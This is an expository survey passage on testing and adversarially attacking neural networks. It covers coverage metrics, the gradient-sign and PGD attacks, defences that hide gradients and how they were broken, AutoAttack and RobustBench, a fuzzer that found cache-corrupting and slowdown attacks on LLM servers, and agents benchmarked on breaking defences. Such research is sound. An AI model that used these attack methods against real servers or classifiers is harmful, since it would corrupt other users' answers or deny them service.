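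In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested the idea on a much larger scale. They generated 2,095 sets of test pictures for eight networks, using standard gradient-based attacks with an added term that rewards neuron coverage. Higher coverage was strongly associated with finding more failures in only 2 of 64 comparisons, and the relationship was negative in 33. Higher coverage also tended to make the pictures less natural, with a negative relationship in 44 of 64 comparisons.

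Some of the negative results may come from the experiment's design, because a search that must also raise coverage has less freedom to look for failures. Harel-Canada and colleagues report a lack of correlation and warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a search, but they do not call it useless.

*There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) also found that improving coverage did not make networks more robust, and *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) concluded that coverage is a poor indicator of how many faults a set of tests finds. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that the failures early studies credited to high coverage more likely came from the part of the search that directly looked for failures, because adversarial examples occur throughout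 the space that these measures divide.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) reports one result in favour of coverage-driven testing. Retraining a network on inputs generated by gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that coverage-driven tests had uncovered. The two methods therefore seem to find somewhat different failures, as fuzzers and language models do in V8.

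Newer measures try to describe the neurons' outputs more precisely, which causes other problems. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) examined a leading measure that uses the variance of those outputs. Suppose that two tests give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, which have a variance of 100. Adding tests with outputs 5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5, so the measured coverage falls even though there are more tests. The measure avoids this by ignoring any test that lowers the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. In the paper's experiments, changing the order lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't tell when to stop.

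This makes it hard to apply Böhme's estimate of the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour to neural networks. If every distinct set of neuron outputs counts as a behaviour, nearly every input shows a new one, and the estimate stays close to 1 however long the test runs. Grouping similar outputs, as TensorFuzz does, would lower the estimate, but the result would depend on the distance the tester chose.

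### Servers that mix up requests

A language model that answers many people at once depends on another layer of software, the server. As the model reads a text, the server stores intermediate results in memory, in the KV cache, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. To save time, the server also processes different people's requests together and reuses stored results when two requests begin with the same text. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*, tested two widely used open-source servers, vLLM and SGLang.

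The fuzzer GRIEF searches for attacks that an ordinary customer could carry out using only valid requests. Each request is harmless alone, so GRIEF treats a timed series of requests as a single input. It changes when requests arrive, cancels some, and splices series together. It uses response times, memory use and cache events as feedback.

A wrong answer from a language model doesn't show that the server has failed, so GRIEF runs a suspicious series again under controlled conditions and compares the answers. Small rounding differences can change a word even when nothing is wrong. GRIEF therefore looks at the first place where the two answers differ. If the original word was almost as probable in the second run as the word that replaced it, GRIEF dismisses the difference, but it treats a large gap in probability as evidence of a bug.

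Zhao and colleagues report 15 vulnerabilities, although their breakdown by type adds up to 13. Developers had confirmed ten, and two had CVE numbers. Seven of the 13 let one request corrupt the state of another, four let one customer slow down the rest, and two crashed or stalled the server.

In a test of one slowdown, one client attacked a server by sending valid requests one at a time while eight others used it normally. Before the attack, the other clients received the first word of an answer in about 12 milliseconds. During the 47-minute attack, only 16 of their requests received a first word, typically after about 19 seconds. The server reported no errors, and its speed returned to normal once the attack stopped.

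The corrupted state is harder to notice. In tests with school mathematics problems, one of these bugs caused the model to use stale results from the cache and give fluent, well-formatted answers that were wrong. The attack changed neither the victim's question nor the model's weights, so a more robust network would not have prevented it. However, the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the model gave. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the attacker's text with unrelated text, each affected victim received the same corrupted answer.

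## Small pixel changes that fool image classifiers

An image classifier can also fail when the software around it works correctly. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and others reported that they could make neural networks mislabel a photograph by changing it so slightly that people couldn't see the difference. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) notes that the same altered picture often caused errors in several networks, even ones with different designs or training data.

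The usual measure of progress has since become a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of colour pictures in ten classes, including cats, horses, ships and trucks. Each picture is 32 pixels square with three colour values per pixel, so a network receives 3,072 numbers. Each is a whole number from 0 to 255, and the attacker may raise or lower it by at most 8. On a scale from 0 to 1, this perturbation budget is $\varepsilon = 8/255$, or about 3% of the range. Otherwise the standard threat model applies, in which the attacker knows all the weights.

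With up to 17 choices for each value, a picture has about $10^{3{,}780}$ permitted versions, so nobody can try them all. Testers instead report *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures that the network still labels correctly under the strongest attack they have tried. This figure can be too high, because an attack may miss a version that fools the network, but it can't be too low, because a successful attack proves that the network fails on that picture.

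### A single step along the gradient

As a formula, the attacker's search for the most damaging change $\delta$ is:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Szegedy's team had used a slow, general-purpose optimisation method. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a single step, the *fast gradient sign method*:

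$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values once and uses only its signs. If raising a pixel value would increase the loss, the attacker raises it by the maximum allowed amount, and otherwise lowers it by the same amount. The size of the gradient doesn't matter because each pixel value has its own limit, so changing one value less doesn't allow the attacker to change another more.

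To explain why such small changes have so much effect, Goodfellow and colleagues considered a very simple classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that it answers "cat" if the total is positive. A change $\delta$ shifts the total by $\sum_i w_i\delta_i$. If the attacker chooses every sign to push the total in the same direction, the shift is

$$\varepsilon\, m\, n,$$

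where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average size of a weight. For a CIFAR-10 picture and an average weight of 0.01, that is $\tfrac{8}{255} \times 0.01 \times 3{,}072 \approx 0.96$.

If the signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. When all the weights have the same size, the typical shift is only $\varepsilon\, m \sqrt{n} \approx 0.02$, about 55 times smaller than the attacker's. Suppose the classifier turns a total $s$ into a probability using $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and a picture of a cat scores 0.5, which gives "cat" a probability of 62%. Random noise within the budget leaves this at about 62%, but the attacker's change lowers it to 39%, so the label changes.

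Experiments with handwritten digits showed the same difference between random and chosen changes. An ordinary network mislabelled 89.4% of the pictures that the one-step method had altered. Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on digits with random noise of the same size, but these networks still mislabelled 86.2% or 90.4% of the altered pictures, depending on the type of noise. Training on pictures altered by the one-step method reduced the figure to 17.9%. The budget in these tests was 0.25, far larger than 8/255, but people could still read the digits because they are almost pure black and white.

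Real networks are not simple weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common ones behave almost like them. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. Researchers still dispute why adversarial examples exist, but the one-step method works regardless of the explanation.

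### Many smaller steps

When a network is not linear, its gradient changes as the picture changes, so one large step can go in a direction that is no longer useful. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, takes several smaller steps and recalculates the gradient each time:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x\,\text{loss}(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted one. If the step size is 2/255 and a pixel value is 7 units above the original, the next step could take it to 9 above, and the projection would return it to 8. The search usually starts at a random point within the budget.

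PGD might still stop at a minor peak of the loss and miss a much higher one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The searches ended at many peaks that were far apart but almost equally high. The team conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher ones, but acknowledged that isolated higher peaks could exist.

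### Training on the attacker's pictures

Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train networks as well as to attack them. Instead of minimising the average loss on the original pictures, *adversarial training* minimises it on the worst permitted version of each picture:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} \text{loss}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

At each training step, the defender first works on the inner part, which is the attacker's problem, by running PGD against the current weights. The defender then works on the outer part by adjusting the weights so that the classifier gives the altered pictures their original labels. Because the weights have changed, the next step needs new altered pictures. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual ten-step attack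 makes each training step take nine times as much compute.

Even when the loss is small, adversarial training doesn't guarantee that the network will resist every permitted change, because PGD only approximates the inner maximum. In 2017 the team's CIFAR-10 network had 46% robust accuracy, and the team wrote that "secure neural networks are within reach". On the public leaderboard RobustBench, which uses a stronger attack, the network now scores 44.04%. An ordinary network scores 0.0% there.

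The improvement came with lower accuracy on unaltered pictures. Mądry's network labels 87.14% of them correctly, compared with 94.78% for the ordinary one. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculated this loss for every adversarially trained model on RobustBench. The 98 models for the 8/255 test average 87.5% on unaltered pictures, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5%, so on average they make 25 times as many mistakes.

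Adversarial training accounts for part of the 12-point gap, but many of the robust models also use older network designs. On average, the robust models trail ordinary networks of the same or a similar design by 7.6 points. Bunzel often had to use a similar design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one. For the 41 models with an exact match, the gap was 7.9 points. The gap is much larger on CIFAR-100, a similar test with 100 classes, where the robust models trail ordinary networks of matching design by 17.5 points.

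### Defences that hid the gradient

Since adversarial training is slow and reduces accuracy, many researchers looked for defences without these drawbacks. A simple one would round every pixel value to one of a few levels before the network receives it. Most tiny changes to a pixel would then have no effect, so the gradient would be zero almost everywhere and PGD would have no direction to follow, just as the fuzzer AFL had none with the 14-character password. But the adversarial examples would still exist, because a slightly larger change can push a value over a rounding threshold.

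*Imbalanced Gradients* (2020) lists several ways defences have hidden useful gradients, often unintentionally. Some defences include a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding. Others add randomness, which changes the gradient from run to run, or use such long chains of calculation that the gradient shrinks to nothing or becomes enormous. An attacker can often get around this by replacing the step that has no usable gradient with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient, or by averaging over many random runs. The attacker can also create adversarial images using another network, since these images often fool more than one.

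In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner used such methods to break most of a group of defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) counts seven broken defences, while *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) counts eight. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and others broke thirteen more. *AutoAdvExBench* reports that later analysis has shown over thirty peer-reviewed defences to be ineffective. It adds that researchers no longer consider breaking a single defence worth publishing, which is why these papers attack many at once.

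Some tests can reveal that a defence hides its gradient without requiring a new attack. One check in *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) lets the attacker change every pixel value by half of the full range. This is enough to turn any picture uniform grey, so no network should keep its accuracy. Another check switches to a stronger attack, and a truly robust network shouldn't lose much accuracy. Two published methods, Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, showed warning signs of a hidden gradient. Each still has about 36.5% accuracy under attack on RobustBench, so a defence can hide its gradient and provide some real robustness.

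The problem continued after 2020. *Diffusion purification* adds noise to a picture and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, in the hope of removing the attacker's change too. The process is random and requires a very long calculation. Talluri reports that when Kassis and others calculated its gradients correctly and sampled enough random runs in 2025, its apparent robustness collapsed, even with a majority vote over several runs.

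### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Many of the inflated scores arose because defenders tested their own work with a badly chosen attack. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein combined four attacks into AutoAttack, a package that needs no tuning. A picture counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

The first two attacks are forms of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses the standard loss, $-\log p$, which becomes almost flat when $p$, the probability the network gives the right label, is very close to 1. Overconfidence can therefore hide the gradient, so the second attack uses a loss that doesn't flatten this way. The third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients, so hiding them has no effect on it. It changes random squares of the picture and keeps the changes that bring the network closer to a wrong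 label.

Talluri reports that Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points. RobustBench uses AutoAttack to rank models. Four published defences from 2019 and 2020 have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35% on RobustBench, although they label about 90% of unaltered pictures correctly.

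A fixed set of attacks can't anticipate every defence, so Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues restrict which models *RobustBench* accepts. A model should have gradients that are generally non-zero, use no randomness, and run no optimisation procedure when it labels an image. They say defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without adding much robustness. The rules would exclude diffusion purification.

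The leaderboard also accepts models with a certificate, a proof that no permitted change to a picture alters the model's label. One model provably labels at least 32.24% of the pictures correctly under any permitted attack. It labels 32.64% correctly under AutoAttack, so its accuracy under the worst permitted attack is between those two figures. But it labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly.

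### Attacks made for one defence

An *adaptive attack* is designed with knowledge of the defence it targets. Croce and colleagues welcome such attacks because developers could otherwise adjust their defences, deliberately or not, to do well against AutoAttack. RobustBench publishes both the AutoAttack score and the lowest score anyone has obtained.

The difference matters most for components that developers add to an existing robust network. One of them, MeanSparse, removes small variations in the outputs of neurons. Another adds a "neural ODE" block, a layer that works by solving a differential equation. The table gives robust accuracy for four such combinations on RobustBench, with the CIFAR-100 figures from its RobustBench page for that test:

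| Added component | Original network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse on the top CIFAR-10 network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In tests with AutoAttack, every component appeared to improve the network's robustness by one to five points. Under the strongest attack, each network with an added component did worse than the original network had done alone. For MeanSparse, the attackers used PGD with a smooth approximation of the added operation. For the neural ODE block, they also tried images made to fool the original network, and many of these also fooled the network with the block added.

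The table removes the evidence that the components help, but it doesn't prove that they do harm, because the original networks might also score slightly lower under an attack designed for them. Bunzel's analysis uses only AutoAttack scores, so it ranks the first MeanSparse model as the most robust on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench ranks it second.

Even ordinary adversarial training can mislead AutoAttack somewhat. *Imbalanced Gradients* describes a subtler problem than a hidden gradient, in which one part of the loss dominates the gradient and pushes the search in a poor direction. Talluri reports that an attack designed to avoid this problem did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

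### The scores from 2018 to 2026

RobustBench's best CIFAR-10 models from different years, by the lowest score anyone has obtained for each, show how progress has slowed:

| Year | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

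Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first two years and by 8 in the next four. Accuracy on unaltered pictures also improved, and the 2024 network is only about one point below the ordinary network on the leaderboard. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the 2024 network with 300 million pictures from an image generator.

They also tried to predict how far this approach could go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial pictures each, and repeated this with generators of different quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss:

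$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training pictures, and the other letters are constants that the team estimated from the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays. In the team's main version, $B$ and $E$ also depend on how realistic the generator's pictures are.

According to the formula, earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too little data. The team therefore trained a network with 79 million weights. For the same amount of computation, it scored about one point higher than the previous record-holder, which had 267 million.

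Its long-range forecast was much less encouraging. Even with unlimited, perfectly realistic training pictures, robust accuracy would level off near 90%. Matching the team's estimate of human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. The top network took a little over $10^{21}$, so the forecast extends the curve by a factor of nearly a billion. It also assumes that nobody finds a more efficient training method. The conclusion that more computation alone won't solve the problem soon is therefore safer than the 90% figure.

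Bunzel wrote in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench still dated from 2024. Other researchers have reported gains since then. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) describes a component that raised the robust accuracy of a small adversarially trained network by 4.99 points, with a modest loss of ordinary accuracy.

In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaces a network's final step, which normally computes weighted sums, with one that measures how far a picture's features are from a typical example of each class. The new step includes an abrupt choice between classes, which obscures the gradient, so Wang built an attack that uses several substitute networks with usable gradients. This is a better test than AutoAttack alone, but Wang designed both the defence and the attack. Given what happened to MeanSparse, both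 2026 results remain provisional until other people have tried to break the defences.

### When the altered picture no longer shows a horse

The 8/255 test assumes that a permitted change never alters what a person sees. Bartoldson and colleagues checked this on the 2,629 of 10,000 test pictures where AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and the language model GPT-4 labelled the altered versions, and the three people then labelled the originals.

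The labellers were on average 25 points less accurate on the altered pictures than on the originals. Some objects had become unrecognisable. Other pictures clearly seemed to show something else, and most labellers gave them the same wrong label as the network did. The team classed 727 of the pictures as invalid, meaning the original label no longer fitted. A picture counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers identified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence.

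| | All 10,000 pictures | 9,273 pictures without the invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best network | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated upper limit) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The figures for people assume that they would correctly label all 7,371 altered pictures that the network got right. The team didn't test this, so the true figures are probably somewhat lower. AutoAttack generated the changes to mislead the network, and changes designed to mislead people might fool them more often. Three people from the same research team are also a very small sample.

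The human score of 90.46% is close to the 90% limit in the scaling forecast, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat each figure as support for the other. The match is suggestive, but the human score depends on pictures made to fool one particular network. Attacks on a better network would produce different pictures, perhaps with a different share of invalid ones.

The better-supported finding is that the test's expected answers are sometimes wrong. For about 7% of the test pictures, the best network's "failure" may be a reasonable answer because the changes altered what the picture shows. This happens more with robust networks because fooling them often requires changing the object's visible shape, whereas an ordinary network can be fooled by changes that look like faint noise to people. These invalid pictures explain only some of the best network's errors, since it still gets about a fifth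 of the valid pictures wrong.

### Attacks outside the pixel budget

A *patch attack*, such as a sticker, exceeds the 8/255 limit on pixel changes, but only in one small area of the picture. An attack on a physical object also has to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so the attacker searches for a pattern that keeps the classifier's loss high on average over many simulated views. In 2017 Athalye and others used this method to 3D-print a turtle that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles.

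A network that resists small pixel changes may not resist other changes. Croce and colleagues tested networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog. An ordinary network labelled 74.4% of them correctly, but three adversarially trained networks labelled only between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Fog is an extreme case, and Croce and colleagues report that adversarial training helps on average across a wider set of natural distortions. Talluri describes a larger comparison of 16 models under nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging kind of attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing.

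Training on more pictures might also be enough to make networks robust to such changes. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, tested 36 image models whose training sets ranged from 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They covered pictures with coloured geometric patterns, inserted other objects, added noise and blur, and used paintings or drawings in place of photographs. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of pictures the model had labelled correctly but got wrong after the change.

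Ten times as much training data lowered the attack success rate by 3.2 percentage points on average. On the fitted line, the rate falls from about 36% for the smallest dataset to 23% for the largest, which is about 18,000 times bigger. Some of this modest gain may come from model size, because models trained on more data also tended to be larger. Ten times as many weights lowered the rate by 13.4 points. The best model, DINOv2-G, had a rate of 10.3%. Two models trained on about 155 times as much data did nearly as well, which suggests that careful selection of the training pictures matters more than their number.

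Zimmerli and colleagues also retrained a network on pictures covered with geometric patterns. The network then handled new shapes, but not new colours. Six people labelled more than 93% of these pictures correctly at every level of difficulty, so the changes, unlike some of AutoAttack's, did not hide the object from viewers. Most of the changes in this study were the same for every model, whereas PGD searches for the worst change to each picture for one network. An attacker who searched patterns and colours this way would probably succeed more often.

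### Language models as attackers

Adaptive attacks give the best evidence about a defence, but each one takes an expert's time. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench to test whether language models could do this work. They searched more than 600,000 research papers and found 211 distinct defences with published code. Most of the code wouldn't run after a few hours of effort, often because it relied on outdated software. That left 51 working implementations of defences from 46 papers, to which they added 24 implementations with tidier code from a course for students.

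An agent received 1,000 pictures and the code of a defence, and had to return altered versions of the pictures within the budget, which was 8/255 for CIFAR-10. It succeeded if the defended network's accuracy fell to less than half its original level. The task has an unusually clear test of success, since anyone can run the network on the altered pictures and count the errors.

| Model | 51 defences from research code | 24 defences from the course |
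|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |

The 13% figure is approximate because the paper's counts for that model range from six to nine of the 51 defences. The agents did much better on the course code, which was written to be easy to analyse.

Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four stages, which show where the agents had trouble. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to label a picture in the required form, obtained a gradient for 22, carried out a one-step attack on 13 and completed a PGD attack on 11. Many failures were therefore ordinary programming problems. No model broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

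Other failures needed more insight to fix. When a defence hid its gradient, the agents never worked out how to recover a useful one. In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no gradient with one that always returned the sum of the pixel values, which gave the attack a gradient unrelated to the network's mistakes. Giving the agents the published paper that had broken a defence didn't significantly improve their results.

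These scores date from early 2025. By the summer of 2026, AI agents could fully compromise Chrome, so current models would probably break many more of the defences. The cost was already low, at $0.51 to $3.74 per defence. Croce and colleagues had chosen a fixed set of attacks for RobustBench partly because adaptive attacks take so long to design. If an agent can design one for a few dollars, researchers could use it to test a new defence before publishing.

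## The dispute over whether adversarial examples are bugs

A classifier that calls a slightly altered picture of a cat a truck has a bug in the broad sense, since its makers didn't intend that answer. Researchers who dispute whether adversarial examples are bugs use the word more narrowly. They call an adversarial example a bug if it exploits an accident of one network's training, and a "feature" if it exploits patterns that help to tell cats from trucks, even though people can't see them. Better-made networks might avoid the accidents, but any network that learns whatever helps it classify pictures will tend to learn the patterns too.

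### Training on pictures with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the tiny changes in adversarial examples contain anything a network can learn from. Their experiment had four steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on ordinary pictures.
2. Choose a target class for each training picture, and use PGD to alter the picture slightly until the network assigns it to that class.
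3. Give the altered picture the target class as its label.
4. Train a new network on these pictures alone, and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. The budget limited the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. For CIFAR-10, the limit was 0.5, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1. A change of that size, spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, would alter each by a little over 2/255.

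The team chose the target classes in two ways. In the random-label set, each picture got a random class. In the shifted-label set, each picture got the next class in the list, so every cat got the label "deer" and every deer got the label "dog". They also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
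|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-label set | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Shifted-label set | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on Restricted ImageNet.

The shifted-label result is more surprising because everything a person can see in those pictures is paired with the wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would call ordinary cats deer and get almost nothing right. The new network instead gave the correct label to 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures and the shifted label to only 16.2%. It must have learned mainly from the tiny changes, and what it learned also worked on unaltered pictures.

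As a control, the team repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained network in the first step. Small changes rarely fool such a network, so the altered pictures contained few useful traces of the target class. The new network learned the visible shapes. It gave the shifted label to 65.5% of the test pictures and the correct label to 5.8%.

### Useful and robustly useful features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. They scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is *useful* if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

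$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0.$$

It is *robustly useful* if this remains true after the attacker has made the worst permitted change to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\ y\, f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0.$$

In this debate, a *non-robust feature* is useful but not robustly useful. Suppose a feature's correlation with the label is 0.3 and an attacker can shift its value by 0.5. Under attack the correlation becomes −0.2, so the feature points to the wrong class. A feature with a correlation of 0.8 that an attacker can shift by only 0.1 keeps a correlation of 0.7, so it is robustly useful.

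Ordinary training rewards accuracy alone, so it doesn't distinguish between these two features. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that networks rely on many real but fragile patterns, and that attacks work by reversing them.

Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that this definition has a gap. Mixing a robust, useful feature with one that is useless but easy to change can produce a feature that counts as useful and non-robust, even though its useful part is robust. The team accepted this but pointed out that such mixtures can't explain the shifted-label result. The attack would reverse only the useless part, so the new network would link the useful part to the wrong label and fail on ordinary pictures.

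### Why one altered picture fools several networks

Fragile patterns would also explain transfer, the tendency of adversarial examples made for one network to fool others. If the patterns are properties of the data, networks trained on similar data will learn many of the same ones. An attacker who reverses a pattern to fool one network will then also fool the others that use it.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this explanation with five network designs. They trained each on a shifted-label set made with a ResNet-50. Designs that learned more from this set, as measured by accuracy on ordinary pictures, should use more of the same fragile patterns as the ResNet-50. Ordinarily trained networks of those designs should therefore be easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50, and they were. Five designs is a small sample, but the explanation could easily have failed this test.

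### Leaked features and copied networks

The online journal Distill published several replies to the paper in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (2019), Goh suggested that the new networks might have learned from faint traces of ordinary, robust features. In the random-label set, a visible pattern such as a blue background is initially unrelated to the assigned label. But an attack that pushes pictures towards "plane" may make them all slightly bluer. Blueness then correlates weakly with the label, and a network can learn that correlation.

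To measure this, Goh took ten features from a simple linear classifier, whose robustness can be calculated exactly. A linear model trained on the random-label set with only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The comparable figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%, though Goh writes "out of 88%", which matches the Restricted ImageNet result. Since guessing gives 10%, the leak accounts for at least 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. More complex features might account for more.

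On the shifted-label set, the same method gave 6.81%, worse than guessing. Goh found no evidence of a leak there and thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy. The original team replied that they had designed the shifted-label set partly to rule out such leaks. Goh's result therefore weakens the 63.3% figure as evidence but strengthens the 43.7% one.

Eric Wallace raised another possibility, that the new network was just copying the old one through its labels. Wallace showed that networks can learn useful things from wrongly labelled pictures even without adversarial changes. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) answered that this supports their view. If an old network labels green pictures "frog", a new network can learn to link green with frogs, but this helps on new pictures only because frogs often appear against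 green backgrounds. The answer is convincing on one point, that a copied pattern must be useful, or copying it would not give 43.7% accuracy.

### Adversarial examples that are "just bugs"

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that don't behave like features. The search looked for a change that fools one network while ten others, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, still give the correct label. This steers it away from any pattern that the networks share. Nakkiran then repeated the shifted-label experiment with these examples. The results are for CIFAR-10 with the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel value:

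| | Ordinary PGD | Nakkiran's method |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that fool the target network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Attacks that also work on a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Correct labels after training on the shifted-label set | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| Shifted labels after training on the shifted-label set | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Nakkiran's examples fool the target network almost every time but hardly ever fool another one, and a new network trained on them learns nothing about the real classes. The same network therefore has adversarial examples of both kinds, and the search determines which kind is found.

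The ordinary PGD results also qualify the original finding. Engstrom and colleagues stress that their network followed the fragile patterns more often than the visible shapes, by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's repetition, the network followed the visible shapes more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. When Nakkiran limited the total change instead, the network followed the fragile patterns slightly more often, by 33.2% to 27.3%. The patterns are useful in every version, since even 23.7% is more than twice the rate for guessing, but whether networks follow them more often than the shapes seems to depend on the details of the attack.

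Nakkiran also constructed a task with no fragile patterns. The pictures are either all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is 1, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when Nakkiran trained a network until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training pictures, including those with wrong labels, a change of 0.01 fooled it on almost every test picture. To fit the wrong labels, the network had to change its answer abruptly between very similar pictures. When training stopped after one pass through the data, the network was robust.

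Engstrom and colleagues responded that they had never meant to say that adversarial examples can't be bugs, only that some come from useful patterns, so fixing bugs will not remove them all. They also said Nakkiran's results supported their account of transfer, because the examples that don't transfer are the ones from which networks learn nothing useful. The response is a fair defence of the experiments, but it makes a much weaker claim than the paper's title. The evidence supports the weaker claim, and nobody in the exchange measured what share of a network's weaknesses each cause explains.

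### Features or shortcuts?

A pattern can raise a classifier's accuracy without being much use for anything else. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, therefore tried other ways of training. They used one set of pictures built to contain only the features that an ordinary network responds to, and another built to contain only those that an adversarially trained network responds to. Some networks learned from these pictures with labels. Others learned without labels, for example by removing noise or filling in missing parts, and the team then trained a simple classifier on what each had learned.

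On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, networks trained with labels on non-robust features reached 64.5% of the accuracy they reached with ordinary pictures. Networks trained by noise removal reached only 14.1%. With robust features, the figures were 88.0% and 86.1%, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training.

That conclusion is compatible with the 2019 experiments, which also trained networks with labels. A classifier will learn a shortcut if it improves accuracy on new pictures. But the result is evidence against treating the fragile patterns as properties of the pictures alone, since their usefulness depends heavily on how a network learns.

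### Features that share space

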